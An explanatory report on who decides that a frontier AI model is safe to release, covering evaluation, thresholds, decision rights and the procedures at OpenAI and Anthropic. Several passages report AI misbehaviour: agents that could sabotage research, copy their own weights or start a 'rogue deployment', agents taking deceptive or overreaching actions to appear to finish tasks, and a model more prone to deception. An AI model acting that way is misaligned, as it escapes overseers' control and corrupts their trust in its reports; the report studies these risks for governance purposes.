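# Who decides that an AI model is safe to release: ownership, independent evaluation and the release record

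## What a release decision is

A release decision is a choice about whether to make a particular AI model available to a particular group of users under stated conditions. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, face this choice several times a year. Their models write software, answer questions about biology and operate computers for users. An ability that helps a network engineer or a vaccine researcher can also help someone break into a hospital's records or make a weapon. A developer therefore tests the model before launch, compares the results with some standard, adds protections, and has a person or committee decide whether to release it.

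A release decision can be a decision to hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). NPR does not report what the bar was, who set it, or who assessed the model against it.

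### Model, system and candidate

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs such as answers. Users almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model may use, filters on inputs and outputs, and rules about who may have an account.

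Two systems that use the same model can differ considerably in risk. In June 2026, the developer Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards to lower risk. On some topics, an older, less capable model answers in its place. Anthropic tuned these safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this split for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

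The claim that a model is safe to release is incomplete unless it specifies the system and the users. A release decision is about a candidate, the exact version of a model and its surrounding system that somebody proposes to release. If an engineer loosens a filter after the tests, the test results apply to a different candidate from the one users will get.

### From finished training to public use

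The developer of a fictional model, M, has just finished training it and now has to decide whether to offer it to the public.

Such a candidate goes first to the evaluators, who test it and report the results. They run two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when someone competent tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software or guide a beginner through laboratory work with a pathogen. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections hold when someone attacks them, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. Both are needed because a model that refuses every dangerous question may still be able to answer all of them, so an evaluator who records only the refusals learns little about its capability.

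Capability tests typically err by underestimating a model, because a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a strong model look weak. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, and seven of the twelve included elicitation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

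The next step is to compare the model with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, that trigger a requirement or bar release when a model reaches them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that some developers withhold release or stop development when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safety and security measures at each successive threshold.

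Where a threshold calls for safeguards, the developer adds them, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, monitoring how people use it or limiting who gets access. Evaluators then assess the model again, because a planned safeguard has not yet reduced any risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that established risk-management standards treat this as a loop, in which risk is assessed, mitigated and reassessed until it is acceptable or the developer halts the release. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and it will rarely be zero for a capable model.

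The results then go to the approver, the person or body with authority to approve or refuse the release. The approver can also set conditions, such as a smaller group of users or a limit on what the model may do unattended. After launch, staff watch for misuse, ways around the safeguards and abilities that the tests missed. Their findings may reopen the decision.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in this order. Developers commonly test during training and again after launch, and engineers may build safeguards long before the final capability results are in. Even so, nobody can judge whether safeguards are sufficient without knowing what they have to contain.

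### Kinds of release, and which can be undone

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ most in what the developer can take back.

| Kind of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff, and the AI agents they run | The use, at any time; the weights remain, and someone may steal them |
| Vetted users | People or organisations that the developer has checked | Each user's access |
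| Public interface | Anyone with an account, through a website or a programming interface | Everyone's access, though not the harm that users have already done |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who copies the file | The offer of the file, but none of the copies |

With the first three, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw the model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

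A developer cannot switch off a model once people have downloaded its weights. Filters and monitoring belong to the system around the model, so a person who runs the weights on their own machine can leave them out. Protections inside the model are only somewhat harder to remove. Developers can suppress dangerous knowledge with techniques known as machine unlearning, but Ziosi and colleagues report that a hostile user can easily restore it, for instance by training the model a little further. An approver considering a release of downloadable weights should therefore judge the model as though most of its safeguards were already gone, and should assume that the decision is permanent.

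The difference gives developers a reason to offer a model to vetted users first, learn from what they do with it, and widen access afterwards. Each expansion amounts to a new release decision, even if the weights haven't changed, because it changes who can use the model. The new users may have different skills and intentions, so evidence about a few dozen security firms is of little use in predicting what they will do.

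### Why internal use needs a decision too

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has access. The paper contrasts this with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and put medical devices through clinical trials before sale, and that timing makes sense because the main danger is to the customer.

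METR described three ways in which this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model itself, running as an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could pursue goals that no one intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. A test just before public launch comes too late for all three. METR added that training is harder to reverse than either internal use or public access. A company can quickly end both of those, but the weights remain at risk of theft for as long as it keeps them.

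METR therefore concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and should try to forecast them before training. It also asked for stronger security, better monitoring of internal agents, and published policies on how a company makes these choices. In METR's view, testing before launch prevents harm by outside users and is probably necessary, but it is not enough.

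When METR made this argument, it rested largely on what could happen, but the evidence has since grown. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning that the models produce as they work. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR acknowledged that any company could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and that its own wish to keep good working relationships affected which redactions it contested. If these conditions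 changed the findings, they would tend to soften them.

Incidents also suggest that risks can arise before a launch decision. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence of a compromise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents used the internet "during training and evaluation", according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company then paused training of its most advanced models. Training and evaluation come before the launch decision, so a developer that waits until then to assess risk will miss the risks in those stages.

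Internal use also differs in kind from public use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies configure the model differently for their own staff, give it privileged access, and use it for high-stakes work. It adds that when a public model misbehaves, outsiders notice and the company often responds, but outsiders see no such signs from an internal model. Drug companies, by contrast, must send detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing, well before any sale. Ziosi and colleagues found that far less is known about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external release, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first.

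The case for requiring a decision before wide internal use is more settled than how that decision should work. Unlike a public launch, which has a date, internal use tends to spread as more teams try a new version and someone gives the agents wider permissions. METR has come to favour regular reviews of a whole company. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls these much more promising for risks from misaligned agents than assessing one model at its public launch. But a review every few months could come after a new model has had weeks of broad access. A developer could reasonably require approval before wide internal use and also periodically review everything that is running.

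### Three questions that people often merge

In everyday talk about whether a model "passed", people combine three questions that need different sorts of answers: what the evaluators measured, whether the result meets the standard, and whether anyone should accept the risk that remains.

The question of measurement is empirical, and answering it is harder than reading a score. In its 2026 assessments, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Someone has to read what the agent did before the score can be interpreted.

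Whether the result meets the standard depends on both the model and the standard. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation, whereas AI developers apply capability thresholds that vary from company to company. A careful comparison also leaves room for error. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people get around. Developers often apply their own thresholds without such a margin.

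A recent disagreement shows why the standard and the acceptance of risk need separate answers. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI might speed up AI research itself. METR examined that part with access to a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. These positions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small. A company would lose that warning if it treated low risk as proof that its models had not crossed the threshold. Critics would also be claiming more than the threshold can support if they took crossing it as proof that the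 models are dangerous.

Accepting the remaining risk requires a judgement about which benefits justify which risks, and for whom. Safety engineers have rules of thumb for this, such as sorting risks into those that nothing can justify, those that an organisation should reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. Such rules help with one risk at a time, but a release exposes people to all of a model's risks together, from cyberattacks to manipulation and discrimination, and these have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly decide risk by risk and leave the judgement of the combined risk implicit. It remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

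## Dividing responsibility among teams

Measuring a model, comparing the results with a standard and accepting the remaining risk require different kinds of knowledge. An evaluator who can tell whether a test revealed the full extent of a model's knowledge about pathogens may not know how long the company stores customers' conversations, and may have no authority to refuse a launch. A company therefore needs rules, called decision rights, that settle in advance who makes each decision and whose advice that person must hear first.

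Each decision should have one named owner who is accountable for it, even if a committee debated it. Splitting responsibility for risk between two or more executives is often unwise, mainly because it can dilute that responsibility, as Jonas Schuett argues in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

### Seven functions and their limits

A release involves seven functions, whatever a company calls them. The table shows one workable way to divide responsibility among them. A company could reasonably divide some of it differently, as long as every decision has a single owner.

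| Function and accountable owner | Decides alone | Others must consult it on | Hands over | May not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy: head of safety policy | The thresholds, the safeguards and evidence that each one requires, and what the wording means | New kinds of use | The written standard, to the evaluators before testing | Change the standard for a candidate once testing has begun |
| Evaluation: head of evaluation | Test methods, whether a result is sound enough to report, and the wording of the report | Whether a proposed threshold is measurable; any change to a tested candidate | All results, including failed and inconclusive tests, to the approver | Approve a release or accept a risk |
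| Product: head of product | Which candidate to propose, with which features and for which users | What a proposed safeguard would cost users | The exact candidate and a description of its intended users, to the evaluators | Alter a candidate under test without notice, or choose which results the approver sees |
| Security: head of security | Who can reach the weights, and emergency cuts to staff access | Where the weights will run; access for outside testers; any downloadable release | A written assessment of the protection against theft, to the approver | Refuse evaluators the access they need without referring the dispute to the approver |
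| Privacy: head of privacy | How staff may use personal data, and how long the company keeps it | Training data; monitoring of users; transcripts for outside testers | Conditions on the use of data, to the product and evaluation teams | Weaken a safeguard without telling the approver |
| Release approval: the approver | Yes, no, or yes with conditions; acceptance of the residual risk | Changes to thresholds; wider access | A signed decision with reasons and conditions, to every team | Rewrite a result, or approve a version that the evaluators have not tested |
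| Incident response: incident lead | Whether to restrict or suspend a released model during an incident | The monitoring plan; the means of withdrawing the model | A record of each incident, to the evaluators, the policy staff and the approver | Restore the model to users |

Safety policy staff write the standard but cannot change it once testing starts, because anyone who can change a threshold after seeing the results can make any model pass. They need the evaluators' advice while writing it, because an approver cannot use a threshold that nobody can measure.

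Evaluators send their report straight to the approver, because awkward findings can be left out if a summary goes through the product team first. Evaluators take no part in the release decision. They can report that a model has crossed a threshold or that its safeguards failed, but the approver decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

Product staff know the users and build most of the safeguards, so policy staff should ask them how many harmless requests a new filter would block. Once product staff hand over a release candidate, they should not change it, because test results apply only to the version tested.

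The security and privacy teams can refuse requests, and both can get in the way of testing. Evaluators want deep access to the model, but each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes the same trade-off for auditors. Unresolved disputes over access go to the approver, because otherwise the head of security could stop a test by refusing access. The head of privacy may also limit how much of users' conversations the company stores. Monitoring for misuse may then work less well than planned, and the approver needs to know that before relying on the monitoring.

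The approver accepts the residual risk for the whole company, so nobody else in the table may accept it. The incident lead can switch a model off at any hour without the approver's consent but cannot switch it back on, because restoring access, like any other widening of access, is a new release decision.

### The three lines model

A risk owner is the named person responsible for continuously keeping one risk within its limit, whether or not a release is pending. This role differs from owning a decision. Banks and many other companies assign responsibility for risks using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. In the first line, the people who develop and sell the product manage the risks their work creates. In the second, specialists in risk, law and compliance advise, monitor and challenge the first line. In the third, internal audit checks everyone else's work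 and reports to the board of directors.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) defines internal audit narrowly, as a unit organisationally independent of senior management that evaluates how well the company manages its risks. A developer's in-house evaluation team is not internal audit in this sense, because it tests models and usually answers to management. The board needs its own auditors because outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

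Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes who would fill these roles at an AI company. At the lowest level, the manager leading a product's development or the senior researcher leading a project owns its risks. Above them, responsibility passes through middle managers to the executive in charge of product or research. A chief risk officer oversees them all with help from the risk and legal teams. A team's role depends on its powers, so lawyers who only write opinions are overseers, but they own the risk if they are responsible for compliance.

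By that test, the product and security teams both manage risks, since their staff build the filters and guard the weights. The evaluation and safety policy teams provide oversight, and the privacy team does some of each. Schuett was wary of giving oversight to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because their members rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. This is less of a concern at a developer whose safety staff already write the thresholds and run the tests, but it is still a good reason to put that responsibility in their job descriptions.

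There is better evidence that the model is popular than that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors kept the model's core structure when it revised its guidance in July 2026 (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, and the available evidence covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though their perceptions may not reflect the actual change in risk.

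Critics of the model have found several weaknesses in practice. The people who take risks have often been paid more for making profits than for being careful. Overseers may be too close to the risk-takers, lack the skill to challenge them, or fail to realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. Having several layers of oversight can also create a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whom Schuett quotes, write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett doesn't think these criticisms are reasons to abandon the model, and advises companies to concentrate on how to make it work. For a release decision, the model is mainly useful for finding risks that have no owner, or whose owner nobody checks.

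Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the surrounding systems and of governance, which covers decision rights, escalation and oversight. They judge that governance audits cost least, delay releases least and stay valid longest, because authority inside a company changes less often than models or attacks do. An auditor could check the division of responsibility by examining a past release to see whether the named owner actually made each decision, but this would not show whether the model was dangerous.

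### How the EU Code allocates responsibility

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility in a very similar way. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By September 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the Commission's list.

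That chapter deals with systemic risk, which arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. Signatories commit to defining four responsibilities for it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code:

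- Oversight of the whole process goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product. They assign parts of it to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk.
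- Assurance, meaning evidence for the board that the process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

A company that follows this pattern counts as having met the measure, though it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluators need the computing power as much as the title, because they cannot run large tests without it.

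Executives who gain from a release still own its risk because they can change the product, and because an overseer who took over the risk would have to oversee their own work. The Code addresses this conflict of interest by requiring a separate executive to do the monitoring.

The four responsibilities do not include the release decision itself. Signatories have to send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report describing how they decided to proceed and whether and how independent evaluators informed the decision. But a company could adopt the whole pattern and still leave it unclear whether the head of product or the chief risk officer has the final word on a launch, so it needs a separate rule on who decides.

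### What companies have committed to

Developers' published policies are often vaguer than the Code about who does what. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

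Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%. Several governance criteria directly concern how responsibility is divided.

| What the criterion looks for | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and Nvidia 50%; nine companies 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%; Amazon 10%; nine companies 0% |
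| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, 75% each | Four companies at least 50%; Cohere and xAI 10% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight companies 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven companies 0% |
| A risk committee of the board | Naver and OpenAI, 90% each | Anthropic 25%; nine companies 10% or less |

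Companies did far better at describing how they will make a launch decision than at naming the people who own the risk or check the decision. To score well on the go/no-go criterion, a framework had to specify who decides and on what basis. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approves relevant training and deployment decisions and also oversees how the company carries out its policy. The researchers could not tell whether the officer makes the decisions or advises and challenges those who do; if the officer does both, someone else has to challenge the officer's decisions.

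Companies could probably raise their low governance scores with methods that already exist. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every governance criterion would reach 75%, against 39% for a company that did the same on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted the risk committees, risk officers and internal audit long used in other industries, whereas good methods of analysing frontier risks may not exist yet.

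These figures measure what companies promised in one document, so a more detailed framework scores better regardless of how careful the company is in practice. The criteria also check only whether a process is present, not how good it is. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, so G42's 90% for its management committee deserves some caution. Anthropic's scores are for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

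### How the division fails

The most obvious failure is a risk that nobody owns. Suppose that engineers begin to use the fictional model M as an agent months before its launch. The head of product has nothing to sell yet, the head of security is watching for intruders, and the evaluators have scheduled their tests for the month of the launch. If the agent then damages the company's own research code, each can truthfully say that preventing it was someone else's job. Schuett expects such blind spots especially for diffuse risks. An effective remedy is to keep a list of risks with one named owner for each, and to update it whenever staff put a model to a new use. In this case, the owner should probably be the head of research, whose teams run the agents.

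A risk can also go unmanaged because each of two teams thinks the other is handling it. For example, criminals could use stolen customer accounts to get past M's limits on access. Product staff might consider stolen accounts a security problem, while security staff consider anything a logged-in customer does to be misuse, which product staff monitor. Both teams can look for stolen accounts, provided that one person answers for the result. Schuett accepts that overlapping work can waste effort, but argues that for catastrophic risks companies should err on the side of too much coverage.

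Schuett thinks it plausible that such gaps contributed to some recorded AI incidents, but knows of no public data that would settle the question.

Problems also arise when people treat a team's right to be consulted as a veto. Suppose the privacy team must advise on M's conversation logs and takes five weeks to reply. Product staff wait and the launch is delayed, though nobody has made a decision that anyone could review or appeal. People can also mistake a consulted team's reply for approval. If the privacy team says it has no objection, the approver may take that as permission to launch, even though the team assessed only data retention and not the whole model.

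A deadline for advice prevents the first of these. A short written note from the approver, saying what the advice covered and why they did or did not follow it, prevents the second. If a company wants a team to have a veto, it should say so and state the limits. OpenAI has explicitly given its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and safeguards, an advisory role instead. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group's participation.

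### Combining roles in a small firm

The main schemes allow for small firms, since a firm of ten people cannot fill seven posts. The three lines model describes roles more than departments, and the Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide from the British auditors' institute, notes that in some sectors the people who run risks and those who oversee them may overlap. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code contains lighter rules for smaller companies. One board member may take on most of the oversight, and periodic review by the board can replace an audit department. At least one executive must still support and monitor risk management, but the rules for small firms do not repeat the requirement that this person stay out of research and product development.

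Three people could cover the seven functions. One handles security, privacy and incident response, which all depend on control over the same accounts and logs. Another writes the safety policy and runs the evaluations, which is acceptable if that person records and dates the thresholds before the first test. The founder runs product and approves releases.

Different people should evaluate a model and approve its release. When one person does both, they can accept a doubtful result without having to convince anyone else, and perhaps without anyone else learning of it. If the roles are separate, a founder who approves releases may still be overconfident, but will have read someone else's report before deciding.

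This arrangement leaves the approver with a direct interest in launching, so the evaluator should send the same report to a board member or outside adviser who has no part in running the business. As the firm grows, it should take release approval away from whoever runs product before it separates any of the other paired roles. If it later hires a head of internal audit, it may want to save a salary by having that person oversee risk too. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* permit this only with safeguards for the audit's independence, since the auditor would otherwise be reviewing their own work.

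## How leading AI developers approve a release

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, one or two people make the final decision on a release. At OpenAI, this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the main approval with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Both companies also have boards of directors, whose role ranges from being told about a decision afterwards to having to approve it.

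Most of the rules are in two documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI still relied on the second version of its framework, dated April 2025, for release decisions in 2026. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Both documents cover only extreme risks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Other company rules cover smaller harms, so a model could clear these procedures and still be unfit for release.

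### OpenAI's route to a decision

OpenAI's procedure applies to any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the resulting risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to offer to outsiders, and any agent meant only for internal use that is a substantial advance on earlier systems. An old model can also need another review if the terms of its release change significantly, for instance because OpenAI wants to publish its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the procedure applies.

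Staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer investigation by outside experts or in a laboratory. It also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

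For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out each way the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. Based on both reports, the group can recommend release or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards too weak, it can propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The framework does not specify who writes either report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers who built a filter also assessed how well it works.

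The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk.

Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who advises against a launch the chief executive wants therefore depends on the chief executive for reappointment.

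OpenAI's leadership can even decide without the group. OpenAI says this is so that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out its advice. A deadline for advice would also prevent that, and the chief executive would still hear from the group first. Leadership can use this power outside emergencies too. The framework has a separate fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles an urgent report quickly while its chair and leadership arrange an immediate response.

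The group does have some authority of its own. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a particular severe harm could occur, and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. This gives it considerable influence over whether a result meets the standard, but much less over whether to accept the remaining risk.

The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the board to approve a launch beforehand, nor does it set a deadline for informing the committee. If the committee learns of a decision only after users have the model, reversing it can stop further use but cannot undo harm already done, and would achieve almost nothing if the model's weights were downloadable.

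OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material, so they could discover that leadership had overruled the group. The public is less likely to find out, because for major releases OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not the group's recommendation.

### What OpenAI added in May 2026

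In response to new laws, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the older framework, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI had left out of the older framework.

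The new document leaves the final decision with OpenAI's leadership. For details of how it governs releases, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the older Preparedness Framework that gives leadership this authority. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The documentation changes more. OpenAI now commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if a company approved the fictional model M because no known attack got past its filters, this kind of justification would list the discovery of such an attack as a reason to reassess the model. The justification draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and may also draw on the views of outside experts. OpenAI also records its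 assessment in a Model Report and, for its most capable models, decides every six months whether that report needs an update.

The document also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU, responsibility for overseeing systemic risk there. It does not specify whether they could keep a model out of the EU after the chief executive had approved it. Of the four responsibilities that the EU code asks companies to assign, OpenAI's document clearly assigns only oversight. However, the document is a public summary, and the full version may assign the rest.

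### The Astra decisions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, above High. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests. It then tightened security, began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

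At the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires more than a partial pause. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI may have considered the new controls adequate, or it may have thought the rule did not yet apply because the finding was provisional. The announcement does not identify who chose a partial pause over a full one.

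On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) and made Astra the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The framework allows OpenAI to launch a model that has reached the threshold after adding safeguards. Board members who waited for the formal finding would have had two days to object before the launch, while those who followed the matter from 7 August would have had almost four weeks.

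Later in September, however, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays more of the reasons Saachi Jain gave. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

This refusal is hard to connect with the published procedure. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not deception. Deception matters indirectly, because one way to argue that a capable model is safe is to show that it hardly ever deceives people. Jain's reasons don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group rejected that argument for GPT-6.1 Astra or OpenAI reached its decision in some other way.

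Jackson thought the decision looked right and OpenAI deserved credit for it, but he argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's procedure gives his worry some support, since everyone with a vote either works for the company or sits on its board. The company is as free to approve a release as to refuse one, so its sensible refusal in September is only weak evidence of what it will do next time, when a competitor may be ahead or money may be short.

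### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic recently began organising its main approval around its whole range of models. Early versions of its policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 10 February 2026 the company was still publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026).

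Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use on a chosen date, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each kind of catastrophic risk, Anthropic presents the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report. Other employees criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any resulting plans for development or release. Sending the comments with the report prevents the drafters from quietly dropping an objection.

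The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block a plan. This would give the Responsible Scaling Officer far more power than any member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. How much this power matters in practice depends on the officer's independence. The policy's governance rules do not cover who appoints or can dismiss the officer, and they do not prevent the officer from also holding a job that benefits from launches.

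The same officer interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic limits this concentration of duties somewhat by letting staff take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member.

Once the two have approved a report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. The Trust is an independent body that is supposed to hold Anthropic to its mission of developing AI responsibly, and its trustees own no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). At least 200 employees also receive the complete report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with few redactions. Employees therefore see more than they would at OpenAI,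 which gives them a summary on request.

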